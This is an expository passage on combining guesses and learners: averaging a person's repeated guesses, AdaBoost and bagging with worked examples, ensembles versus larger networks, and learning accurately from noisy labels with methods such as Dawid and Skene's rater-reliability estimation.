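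Averaging one person's two guesses helped much less. The first guesses were off by 918 km and the second by 967 km, while their ordinary average was off by 916 km, only 2 km better than the first guess. The geometric mean was off by 940 km, worse than the first guess alone. After Alexander removed the most absurd answers, the ordinary average was 13 km better than the first guess. Averaging the guesses of two different people reduced the error by about 200 km. These results come from one question, and Alexander calls them only suggestive.

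Psychologists have found a clearer effect from averaging two guesses by the same person. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. Averaging the two guesses cut the mean squared error from 555 for the first guess to 508 when the second came straight away, and from 542 to 447 when it came three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) lists these results and reports a replication that also found a gain in both conditions.

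When the second guess comes straight away, the gain comes from knowledge that the first guess didn't fully use.

This gain runs out quickly. Van Dolder and van den Assem split each error in the casino data into a part that everyone shares, a personal bias that one player repeats, and noise that changes from guess to guess. Averaging one person's guesses reduces only the noise, while averaging across people also reduces the personal biases. Let τ² be the variance of the personal biases and s² the variance of the noise. Leaving aside the shared part, averaging one guess from each of T people gives an expected squared error of (τ² + s²)/T, while averaging endless guesses from one person gives τ². The two are equal when T = 1 + s²/τ². In these contests τ² was about twice s², so averaging endless guesses from one person would be about as accurate as averaging single guesses from one and a half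 people.

Waiting between guesses helps somewhat. The correlation between a player's first two guesses fell from more than 0.8 when they entered both at once to about 0.5 after several weeks. Players chose their own delays, so waiting may not explain the whole drop. Even with unlimited waiting, van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that averaging one player's guesses is at most as useful as averaging guesses from two people.

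Skill can remove the benefit of averaging one person's own guesses. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) had people estimate how many asterisks they had just seen on a screen. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people were much more accurate and gave nearly the same answer each time, so averaging their own guesses didn't help, though averaging across different people still did.

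## Boosting and bagging: many weak rules from one dataset

Jurors come with their own errors, but someone training a group of learners can partly control where their errors fall by choosing each one's training data. Boosting and bagging both do this with a single dataset. The basic theory assumes that every label in that dataset is correct, so the combined predictor outperforms its individual members, not the labels.

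### Does weak learning imply strong learning?

In the late 1980s, Kearns and Valiant asked whether every problem that has a weak learner also has a strong one. A weak learner, in the strict sense, must beat chance under every weighting of the examples. Mehta's lecture slides, *Boosting*, give the example of a weak rule that marks any email containing "bitcoin" as spam, for which an error rate of 49% would be good enough. A strong learner can reach any chosen error rate above zero, given enough examples. The number of examples it needs must grow no faster than polynomially as the target error rate shrinks, so halving the target might take four or eight times as many.

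There was some reason to doubt that a learner slightly better than chance could always be turned into an accurate one. Kearns and Valiant had found a family of yes/no functions that an efficient learner can predict slightly better than chance, but not accurately, when all inputs are equally likely. However, that learner only has to work under one weighting of the inputs. Schapire (1990) proved that the conversion is possible for learners that do slightly better than chance under every weighting.

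His construction trains three rules. Rule 1 learns from the ordinary examples. Rule 2 learns from a mixture in which rule 1 is right exactly half the time, so copying rule 1 would be useless. Rule 3 learns only from examples on which rules 1 and 2 disagree. Then the three vote. If each rule errs with probability at most α on the kind of examples it trained on, the vote errs with probability at most

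3α² − 2α³

With α at 40%, this is 35.2%. Three independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time do exactly as well, but their independence is a matter of luck. Schapire gets the same result by choosing what each rule learns from. Each trio can then serve as one member of a larger trio, and repeating this brings the error down to 28.4%, then 19.7%, 10.1%, 2.8% and 0.2%, using six levels and 3⁶ = 729 rules in total.

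### AdaBoost, step by step

A few years later Yoav Freund and Schapire replaced the nested trios with something much simpler, AdaBoost. It keeps one weight for each of the n training examples, starting at 1/n, and repeats four steps:

1. The weak learner returns a rule that does better than chance on the weighted examples.
2. AdaBoost adds up the weights of the examples that the rule gets wrong. This is the weighted error, ε.
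3. The rule gets a vote of size a = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε). An error of 50% earns no vote, 40% earns 0.20 and 10% earns 1.10.
4. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each wrongly classified example by eᵃ and of every other example by e⁻ᵃ, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

The rules classify a new input by voting, and the label with the larger total wins. The vote size set in step 3 ensures that, after step 4, the examples the latest rule got wrong hold exactly half the total weight. That rule is then no better than chance on the reweighted examples, so the weak learner has to find a different one.

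Suppose five emails, A to E, are arranged in order of length. A, B and E are spam, and C and D are legitimate. The weak learner can only use rules with a single cutoff, "spam if shorter than this" or "spam if longer than this". No such rule classifies all five correctly, because there is spam on both sides of the legitimate emails.

In round 1 the best rule is "spam if shorter than C". It misclassifies only E, so its error ε is 0.2 and its vote is ½ ln 4, or 0.69. E's weight then rises to 0.5, equal to the total for the other four emails. In round 2 the learner picks "spam if longer than D", which classifies E correctly but misclassifies A and B. Their combined weight is 0.25, so the rule's vote is ½ ln 3, or 0.55.

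| Email | Correct label | Starting weight | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | spam | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| B | spam | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| C | legitimate | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| D | legitimate | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| E | spam | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

The first two rules together do no better than the one with the larger vote, which wins whenever they disagree (on A, B and E), so E is still wrong. With the new weights, the best rule is "spam if longer than zero", which calls everything spam. It is wrong only on C and D, which have a combined weight of 0.17, so it gets a vote of 0.80. The votes on E are now 0.55 + 0.80 = 1.35 for spam and 0.69 against, and the votes on C are 0.80 for spam and 0.69 + 0.55 = 1.24 against. Although the third rule can't separate spam from other email on its own, adding it makes the combination classify all five emails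 correctly.

Write γ for a rule's edge over chance, ½ − ε. Freund and Schapire proved that the share of training examples the final vote gets wrong is at most

exp(−2Σγ²)

where the sum runs over all the rounds. The proof is short. Suppose AdaBoost skipped the rescaling in step 4. Each round would then multiply the total weight by 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is the same as √(1 − 4γ²) and never more than exp(−2γ²). If the final vote gets an example wrong, the votes against the right answer add up to at least as much as the votes for it, so the example's unscaled weight is still at least the 1/n it started with. The share of wrong examples therefore can't exceed the total weight that is left.

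With an edge of 0.1 in every round, the bound on training error after T rounds is exp(−0.02T). With 1,000 examples, an error rate below 1/1,000 means no errors, and the bound falls below that once T exceeds ln(1,000)/0.02, or 345.4. So 346 rounds are enough to eliminate training error. With an edge of 0.01, the same guarantee takes about 34,500 rounds.

### What the weak learner has to deliver

Boosting can combine rules that are right 60% of the time into one that scores perfectly on the training data, but only if the weak learner does better than random guessing in every round.

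AdaBoost can't get started on some problems. Suppose an email is spam if it contains exactly one of the words "invoice" and "refund". If the four possible combinations have equal weight, every rule that checks a single word is right about two of them and wrong about two. Each rule then has an edge of zero and gets a vote of zero, so AdaBoost has nothing to combine. Rules that check both words at once would solve the problem, but someone has to think of supplying them.

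John von Neumann's minimax theorem, from game theory, shows that the assumption already guarantees the existence of a weighted vote that classifies every example correctly. Imagine a game in which one player chooses weights on the examples to make the rules fail, and an opponent chooses a mixture of rules. If every weighting leaves at least one rule with an edge of γ, then some fixed mixture gives the right answer at least ½ + γ of the vote on every example. AdaBoost's achievement is to find a perfect vote. The correct labels already contained the answer, but each single rule was too crude to express it.

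### Margins

Boosting often works well on new cases, even though hundreds of rules fitted to the same 1,000 examples could memorise quirks that don't carry over. In an experiment published in 1998, Schapire, Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee boosted decision trees (flowcharts of questions about the input) to recognise printed letters. After five rounds, training error had reached zero and the error on new letters was 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, training error was still zero, but the error on new letters had fallen to 3.1%.

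Their explanation is the *margin*, which is the vote for the right answer minus the vote against it, divided by the total vote. In the five-email example, C has a margin of (1.24 − 0.80)/2.05, or 0.21. Further rounds can increase small margins. In the letter experiment, the smallest margin on any training example rose from 0.14 to 0.55. They also proved a bound on the error for new cases. The bound depends on how many training examples have small margins, the size of the training set and the complexity of the individual rules, but not on the number of rounds.

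Margins alone don't explain how well AdaBoost performs on new data. The statistician Leo Breiman built a variant that achieved larger minimum margins than AdaBoost but made more errors on new data. Lev Reyzin and Schapire later found that Breiman's variant had grown deeper trees than AdaBoost, so the comparison didn't fully isolate the effect of margins.

### How a few wrong labels can ruin boosting

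AdaBoost puts more weight on the examples that its rules get wrong, which is harmful when those examples are mislabeled. If ten rules in a row, each with a weighted error of 40%, all contradict one wrong label, that example will have 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times the weight of an example that all ten got right. Later rules will then tend to fit the wrong label.

When labels are flipped at random, the most accurate model still disagrees with the fewest labels. But AdaBoost minimises a sum of penalties, not the number of disagreements. Each penalty grows exponentially with how strongly the vote goes against the label, so one confident disagreement with a flipped label can add more to the sum than many narrow disagreements.

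Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed in 2008 how badly this can fail. They used four equally common examples, all with the correct answer "yes", and two rules that output numbers. A positive number means "yes", and a larger one means more confidence.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Example 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Example 3 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Example 4 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Rule 1 alone classifies every example correctly. Suppose 10% of the labels are then flipped at random. Rule 1 is very confident about example 1, so the exponential penalty on that example's flipped copies is large and limits rule 1's vote to about 1.1. That vote has little effect on the other three examples, where rule 1's outputs are tiny, so the best fit there comes from giving rule 2 a vote of about 10. On examples 3 and 4 the total is 0.01 × 1.1 − 0.01 × 10, or about −0.09, so the predictor wrongly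 answers "no". The boosted predictor is right only half the time, even though 90% of the labels are correct.

Long and Servedio proved that a dataset like this exists for every rate of random flips above zero and for a broad class of boosting methods, those that minimise a convex penalty. Stopping early doesn't help. In 2023 Yishay Mansour, Richard Nock and Robert Williamson argued that the failure comes from the restriction to weighted votes of fixed rules, and that boosting with a richer class of models can avoid it. Long and Servedio designed their dataset as a worst case, and real datasets are rarely this bad, but milder damage is common. When Thomas Dietterich compared methods for combining decision trees in 2000, boosting did clearly worse than bagging after he added wrong labels to the data.

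### Bagging

Breiman introduced bagging in the 1990s. It trains each model on its own random sample of n examples from a dataset of n, putting each example back before the next draw. Some examples appear in a sample several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. Bagging trains perhaps a hundred models this way and combines them by voting or averaging their outputs. Later models aren't trained to correct earlier mistakes, so mislabeled examples get no extra emphasis.

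Bagging helps most with unstable learners, for which a small change in the data produces a very different model. Decision trees are the standard case, because a few examples can change the question at the top and everything below it. Each tree therefore depends partly on which examples it happened to see, and averaging removes much of that effect. The formula for correlated guesses applies here too. If the trees' outputs have a correlation of 0.5, averaging can at most halve the variance, however many trees are used. Breiman's later *random forests* lower the correlation by considering only a random handful of the input's features for each question in a tree. The random draws only make it easier to separate patterns the data support from the quirks of individual trees.

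The gain from voting depends on how often the members disagree compared with how often they are wrong. Theisen and colleagues bound this gain using r, the rate at which two randomly chosen members disagree divided by the average error rate. For yes/no questions, voting reduces the average error rate by a fraction between r − 1 and r, provided the ensemble is "competent", which roughly means that narrow majorities are right at least as often as they are wrong. If the average tree errs on 20% of cases and two trees disagree on 30%, r is 1.5 and the vote errs on at most 10%. If they disagree on only 5%, r is 0.25 and the vote errs on at least 15%.

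In those experiments, models large enough to fit the training data perfectly gained consistently less from voting, and r often dropped below 1 as models reached that size. Random forests were the exception. Most modern neural networks are large enough to fit their training data perfectly, so the case for averaging them is less obvious.

### Networks that differ only in their starting point

If ten neural networks with the same design are trained on the same images, each starting from different random numbers, the average of their predictions is usually more accurate than any one network's. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) did this in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* with ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories.

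| What they trained | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| One network (average of ten) | 71.66% |
| Ten networks, outputs averaged | 76.85% |
| Ten networks trained jointly as one sum | 68.88% |
| One network trained to match the ten | 73.74% |
| One network trained to match one other | 73.14% |

Each of the ten networks got essentially all its training images right, and their scores on new images typically differed by less than half a point, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come from good networks making up for badly trained ones. Size alone doesn't explain it either, since the jointly trained sum has as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the ensemble and did worse than a single network.

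Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that images often contain several features that each identify the category. A car has wheels, headlights and windows, and most photographs of cars show all three. In a simplified version with two features per category, 80% of the images show both features and 20% show only one. A network quickly learns whichever feature of each category its random start favours, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images correctly. Those images then barely affect its training, and the other 10% are too few to teach it the second feature, so it memorises them. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones. Another network may learn the other feature. With enough networks, each feature has been learned by at least one of them, and their average classifies nearly every image correctly.

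The same idea explains *distillation*, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Suppose one car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. The image's label is just "car", but a teacher ensemble that detects cats' eyes also gives "cat" a small score. To reproduce that score, the student has to learn to detect cats' eyes, even though it could label every training image correctly without doing so.

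A student can improve even with a single teacher. This is called *self-distillation* when the two have the same design. If they start from different random weights, each learns one of two features per category, and their choices differ in half the categories. A student that keeps its own features and adds the teacher's goes from half of the features to three quarters. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for small networks on artificial data. If a share μ of the images show only one main feature, a single network misclassifies about 0.5μ of new images, a self-distilled network at most 0.26μ, and an ensemble, or a student trained on an ensemble, at most 0.001μ.

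Those theorems cover two-layer networks on data built to have this structure, so support for real images has to come from experiments. One experiment fed networks only an eighth of the internal signals of an already trained network. A single network's accuracy fell from 76.09% to 70.84%, while the ensemble's fell only from 80.33% to 78.75%. That fits the idea that the signals contain many overlapping ways to reach the answer and that different networks use different ones. Another experiment averaged ten networks that had each learned from the ensemble. Together they reached 75.60%, still short of the original ensemble, as one would expect if those networks had mostly learned the same features. On artificial data without several ways to reach the answer, averaging gave little or no gain.

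Self-distillation seems to violate the data processing inequality. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Pre-training under infinite compute* and report a student model that beats its teacher. They trained a language model (the teacher) with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), had it generate text, and trained a fresh model of the same size (the student) on a mixture of the original and generated text. They measured *loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better, and a drop of 0.1 means the model typically gives the right token about 10% more probability. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57, and the student reached about 3.43.

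The inequality would limit the student to the teacher's knowledge if the student had access only to the teacher's output. But this student also had access to the original text, so it is limited by the information in that text, and the teacher had evidently not extracted all of it. The same is true of Allen-Zhu and Li's student, which also learns from the original images and labels.

If self-distillation is a hidden form of ensembling, combining it with ordinary ensembling should add little. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that, as predicted, averaging self-distilled language models doesn't lower the loss that ensembles of ordinary models approach as they grow. Training on rephrased versions of the documents does lower it, by at least 0.12, so the benefit of rephrasing must come from something other than ensembling.

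### One larger network or several smaller ones

An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much compute to train and run as one of them. That compute could go into a single larger network instead. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a single ResNet-34 with twice the width, and roughly four times the parameters, scored 77.01%, slightly more than ten of the ordinary networks together.

*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified network in which a large set of random features stays fixed and training adjusts only how much each feature counts. It proves that, for a given total number of features, one large model has a lower expected error than any ensemble, as long as the large model's *regularisation*, the penalty that discourages fitting noise, is tuned. Ensembles come close when each member has more features than training examples.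 *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and finds that ensembles of real neural networks do about as well as single networks of the same total size.

However, fixed-feature models are an imperfect stand-in for networks that learn their own features. When Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their comparison with fixed-feature models, the results reversed. In one case on CIFAR-10, a simpler set of photographs, joint training beat averaging by 74.71% to 73.29%, and distilling the ensemble did not improve on a single model.

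Since 2025, several groups have found that ensembles of language models clearly outperform single models when text is scarce but computing power isn't, so that a model has to read the same text many times. To make the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues first tuned the single model's regularisation, and the best setting was up to 30 times stronger than usual. By fitting curves to results from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, they estimated that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as its size grew without limit. They used the same method to estimate that the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would approach 3.34 as members were added, or 3.27 with settings chosen for the ensemble. The measured loss of an ensemble with only three members was already below the single model's estimated limit. Ensembles of models half as large never reached that limit.

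An ensemble can be distilled into a smaller model after training. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models with a loss of 3.32 into a single model of the original size with a loss of 3.36. The single model keeps 83% of the ensemble's improvement and takes an eighth of the compute to run.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain why repetition favours ensembles. In their runs on up to 100 million tokens, the loss on new text was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the data and then rose, as the model fitted accidents of its own training. In their simplified theory, the squared error of E averaged models is

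C + (S − C)/E

where S is one model's expected squared error and C is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. Most of the late rise is in S − C, which averaging divides by E, so an ensemble can go on training for longer. C includes the errors that come from the shared data, and extra members don't reduce it. Four of their language models beat a single model of twice the width, with the same total number of parameters, by 0.16. But these runs used no *weight decay*, the form of regularisation that Kim and colleagues found so important, so the large model was a weaker opponent than it could have been.

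In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) tuned these settings at every size and estimated how much computation is needed before adding a second member helps more than using a larger model or more passes. For U tokens of text, the threshold is about 14,000 × U^1.9 arithmetic operations. With 100 million tokens, that is about 2 × 10¹⁹, enough for a 300-million-parameter model to read the text about 120 times. A third member becomes worthwhile at a little over three times that amount. Ten times as much text raises the threshold about 80-fold, though the fit only covers datasets of 25 to 400 million tokens, far smaller than those used to train commercial models.

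When text is less scarce, a single larger model usually still outperforms an ensemble of smaller ones. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared single models with ensembles of two or three models that had the same total size or training compute, and most of the ensembles had a higher loss. The gap narrowed as the models grew. Larger models make more similar predictions, so averaging them helps less, but the benefit of making a single model larger shrinks faster. If these trends continue, ensembles will eventually outperform single models, though nobody has yet trained ensembles large enough to check.

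Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that training one model most of the way and then splitting it into several saves money but gives up much of the benefit of averaging. Copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the improvement that averaging independently trained models would bring, and copies that separate only for the last tenth would lose about 82%. They also tried rewarding the members for disagreeing. This increased disagreement but made each member less accurate, which cancelled most of the extra gain.

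## Learning from labels that are often wrong

A single model, not just an ensemble, can become more accurate than the labels it learns from, as the spam filter did. In the 1960s, psychologists fitted simple formulas to experts' judgments and found that the formulas could be more accurate than the experts.

### A formula fitted to a clinician

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, from 861 psychiatric patients whose diagnosis was clearly either psychosis or neurosis. He asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate each patient from the patient's 11 scores, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found the weighted sum of the scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings. He didn't use the diagnoses to choose the weights.

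He then checked both the psychologists and the formulas against the diagnoses. The figures below are correlations, where 0 means no linear relation between the ratings and the diagnosis, and higher is better.

| | Psychologists' ratings | Formulas fitted to them |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Mean rating of all 29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

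The differences are small, but 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist they modelled. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons. But the average formula did worse than the mean rating of all 29 psychologists. Goldberg concluded that pooling people's judgments may generally help more than modelling one person, though pooling requires everyone to judge every case.

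His explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Someone who is tired or distracted might rate a profile 4 on Monday and 7 on Friday. A formula gives identical profiles identical ratings, so it can't reproduce that difference. Each formula also has only 11 weights to fit 861 ratings, about 78 ratings per weight, so the psychologist's random ups and downs mostly cancel out, leaving a formula close to the psychologist's usual policy.

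The formula also loses something. A psychologist may know that a high score on one scale matters only if another is low, which a weighted sum can't express. An equation from earlier research on judgment separates the loss from the gain:

r = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

Here r is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the diagnoses. E measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, S how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings, and G how closely those two sums agree. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it reflects any useful knowledge the psychologist has that a weighted sum can't capture. The formula's correlation with the diagnoses is G × E.

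For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, E was 0.46, S was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula scores 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the psychologist, multiplying by S lowers this to 0.24, and the second term adds about 0.05. Replacing the psychologist with the formula therefore gains 0.07 and loses 0.05. For the mean rating of all 29 psychologists, S was 0.89 because averaging had removed much of the inconsistency. The formula gains only 0.04 over the mean rating and still loses 0.05, so it does slightly worse than the mean rating.

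The gain can exceed the loss even when the true rule isn't a weighted sum. Goldberg describes a 1961 experiment in which a person learned such a rule through practice and reached a correlation of 0.84. A weighted sum fitted to that person's answers reached 0.89.

A rival explanation is that part of the advantage comes from the decision to add up the scores and from how they were coded, rather than from the judge's cleaned-up policy. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that linear models with random weights can also outperform real judges. In the studies he discusses, researchers had coded each score so that it was consistently related to the outcome, and adding up such scores may work well with almost any sensible weights.

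Later reviews confirm that the advantage is common. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 259 tasks from 78 papers and found an average correlation of 0.55 for people and 0.64 for the formulas fitted to their judgments. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) also found that the formulas did better on average, and found no clear evidence that it mattered whether the judges were experts or novices.

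In one exception, clinicians and students estimated people's IQs from inkblot tests, and the formulas' correlations were 0.14 to 0.19 lower than the judges' own. Each judge had rated only 30 profiles of ten scores each. This gave only three ratings per weight, too few for random errors to cancel much.

### The price of random mistakes

Nobody knows exactly how much of a clinician's error is random. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) analysed a simpler case in which all the error is random. Each yes/no label is independently wrong with the same probability η, which is below one half. The learner has N candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

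On average, the correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels. By the disagreement formula for the spam filter, a rule with a true error rate of ε disagrees with an additional share ε(1 − 2η), so noise narrows the gap between the two rules but doesn't close it.

With η at 0.4, the gap is a fifth of what it would be with correct labels. Random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap one fifth as large takes 25 times as many. Angluin and Laird's argument leads to a sufficient number of examples, m:

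m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

With this many examples, the chosen rule has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Noise contributes a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)² to the number of examples, which is 25 at η = 0.4 and 2,500 at η = 0.49. As long as η is below 0.5, ε can still be made as small as one likes by using more examples, so noise doesn't limit the accuracy that can be reached. At η = 0.5, the labels contain no information and no amount of data helps.

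The same result follows from Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, and we have to choose between the correct rule and one that is wrong on 10% of emails. Only the labels on that 10% help, because the rules agree on the rest. Each of those labels is a vote for the correct rule with probability 60%. The majority of 101 such votes is right 98% of the time, and it takes about 1,010 emails to get that many. If 49% of the labels are wrong, the same accuracy takes about 10,000 votes, or 100,000 emails.

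In this example, halving the rival's error rate doubles the number of emails needed, but under the formula for m the number quadruples. Laird found a tighter bound that also grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The information per label falls in much the same way. A label that is wrong 40% of the time provides about 0.03 bits of information on the right answer, so it takes at least 34 such labels to provide one bit.

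The learner doesn't need to know η in advance, because it can estimate η from the lowest disagreement rate among the rules. Computation can be a bigger obstacle. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for a very simple family of rules, so no known method is fast in every case. For some families, including this one, they found a fast method that reaches the same accuracy without minimizing disagreements.

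### Ninety wrong labels out of 101

Many neural networks are large enough to memorise every wrong label in their training data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how well networks learn when most labels are wrong. They took correctly labeled images of handwritten digits and, for each one, added 100 examples with random labels. A random label is right one time in ten, so on average 11 of every 101 labels were right, and each of the nine wrong digits got 10. A network trained on this data classified 91% of new images correctly.

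Networks tolerated less label noise when the images were harder to classify. With ten random labels for each correct one, a network reached 85% accuracy on small photographs in ten categories. On ImageNet, a larger collection with many more categories, a network trained with five random labels for each correct one still reached 70%, counting an answer as right if the correct category was among its top five.

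These experiments added random labels to the data and kept all the correct ones. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The total number of labels needed rose 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000, while the share known to be correct fell by a factor of 4.6. The square of 4.6 is about 21, so the increase was close to what Angluin and Laird's formula would suggest, even though their theory covers a different kind of learner.

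Rolnick and colleagues attribute the result to cancellation during training. A network learns through many small adjustments, each based on a batch of examples. Random labels push the network in conflicting directions, while correct labels for similar images push it the same way. Larger batches made training more robust to noise, as we would expect if the effects of random labels cancel out.

In most of these experiments the same image appeared many times with different labels, so the network might only have been learning the most common label for each image. To check, Rolnick and colleagues trained one network with the random labels attached to repeated images and another with them attached to new images. The results were nearly identical, so a network can also learn from the most common label among different images that look alike.

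The *nearest-neighbour* method makes this voting explicit. To classify an email, it finds the most similar emails in the training data and takes a majority vote of their labels. If the labels are wrong at random and all the neighbours have the same correct answer, the vote is as accurate as a jury of the same size. Using too many neighbours brings in emails with a different correct answer, so the best number depends on how much data there is.

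Adjusting a neural network for one image also changes its answers for similar images, which has much the same effect as looking up neighbours. Goldberg's formulas pool even more broadly, since every rating affects weights that apply to all patients. A network that memorises each label separately is like the nearest-neighbour method with one neighbour, and loses the benefit of pooling.

In *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?*, Fujimura, Dohi and colleagues (2025) cite later research which found that networks first learn from the correct majority of labels and tend to memorise the wrong ones only late in training, when there is little left to learn from the correct ones. Stopping at the right time can therefore preserve much of what the network gained from the correct labels.

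### Working out whom to trust

All these methods treat every label alike, but when several people label the same items, it helps to know who is reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. They were studying medical records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true condition may be unknown.

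Suppose Dina, Eli and Fay each label the same 1,000 emails, half of which are spam. Dina is right 95% of the time and the other two 70% of the time, but nobody knows this. If their mistakes are independent and equally common on both kinds of email, their answers will on average look like this:

| | Emails |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 470 |
| Dina disagrees with the other two | 110 |
| Eli disagrees with the other two | 210 |
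| Fay disagrees with the other two | 210 |

In a simplified version with one accuracy per person, the method has four steps:

1. Treat the majority answer as correct. Dina then seems to be right on 890 emails, or 89%, and Eli and Fay on 790 each, or 79%.
2. Use those accuracies to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct. When Dina disagrees with the others, the odds in their favour are (0.79/0.21)² ÷ (0.89/0.11), or about 1.75 to 1. That gives Dina a 36% chance of being right.
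3. Estimate everyone's accuracy again using these probabilities. Each of the 110 emails on which Dina was outvoted now counts as 0.36 of a correct answer for her, not zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

| | Dina's estimated accuracy | Eli's and Fay's | Chance that Dina is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 89.0% | 79.0% | 0% |
| Round 1 | 88.0% | 74.6% | 36% |
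| Round 3 | 88.8% | 72.7% | 50.2% |
| Round 10 | 91.3% | 71.5% | 61% |
| Final value | 95% | 70% | 78% |

Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure". From round 3 on, it uses Dina's answer whenever she disagrees with the other two. This raises the number of correct answers to 950, from 889 with a majority vote. Dina alone also gets 950 right, so the method only matches her score, but it identifies her as the best source without an answer key.

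For three people, there is a shortcut that shows where the information comes from. If two people are right with probabilities p and q and their mistakes are independent, then

2 × (share of answers on which they agree) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Dina agrees with Eli on 680 emails and with Fay on 680, and Eli and Fay agree on 580. The left-hand side is 0.36 for each pair that includes Dina and 0.16 for Eli and Fay. Multiplying Dina's two figures and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.36 × 0.36/0.16 = 0.81, so her 2p − 1 is 0.9 and her p is 95%.

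It could also be −0.9, which would mean that Dina is right only 5% of the time and the others 30%. The pattern of agreement would be the same, so the method requires an assumption about which sign is correct. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language models that grade answers, uses the majority vote to choose the sign.

The full method estimates a table for each rater, giving the probability of each answer for each true class. This allows for class-conditional noise, where the error rate depends on the true class. As Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) explain in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, the probability that an item belongs to a class is proportional to how common the class is, multiplied by each rater's probability of giving the answer they gave if that class is correct. They warn that the standard procedure often estimates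 some error rates as exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely plausible. Their version starts from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time.

The method assumes that people's mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose Fay copies all of Eli's answers. They now agree on all 1,000 emails, while each still agrees with Dina on 680. The shortcut then estimates that Eli and Fay are always right and that Dina is right only 68% of the time. The method adopts Eli and Fay's answer on every email and is right 70% of the time, although Dina is right 95% of the time. Nobody could detect the error from the labels alone, because the labels would look the same if Eli and Fay really were perfect.

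Labelers that make the same mistakes cause the same problem, even if they don't copy each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that on one dataset, Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a plain majority vote at combining labels from language models whose errors were highly correlated. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that many later extensions of the method still assume independence, and proposes modelling the dependence directly.

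### Mistakes that the model inherits

Even with a single source, errors can be correlated if similar inputs tend to get the same wrong label. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of item, both with the correct answer "yes". The first kind makes up 10% of the examples and has the wrong label 60% of the time. The second makes up the other 90% and has the wrong label 48% of the time. The overall error rate is 49.2%, which is below one half. But a rule that answers "no" only for the first kind disagrees with 47.2% of the labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 49.2%. The learner will therefore choose the wrong rule, and more data will make this more certain.

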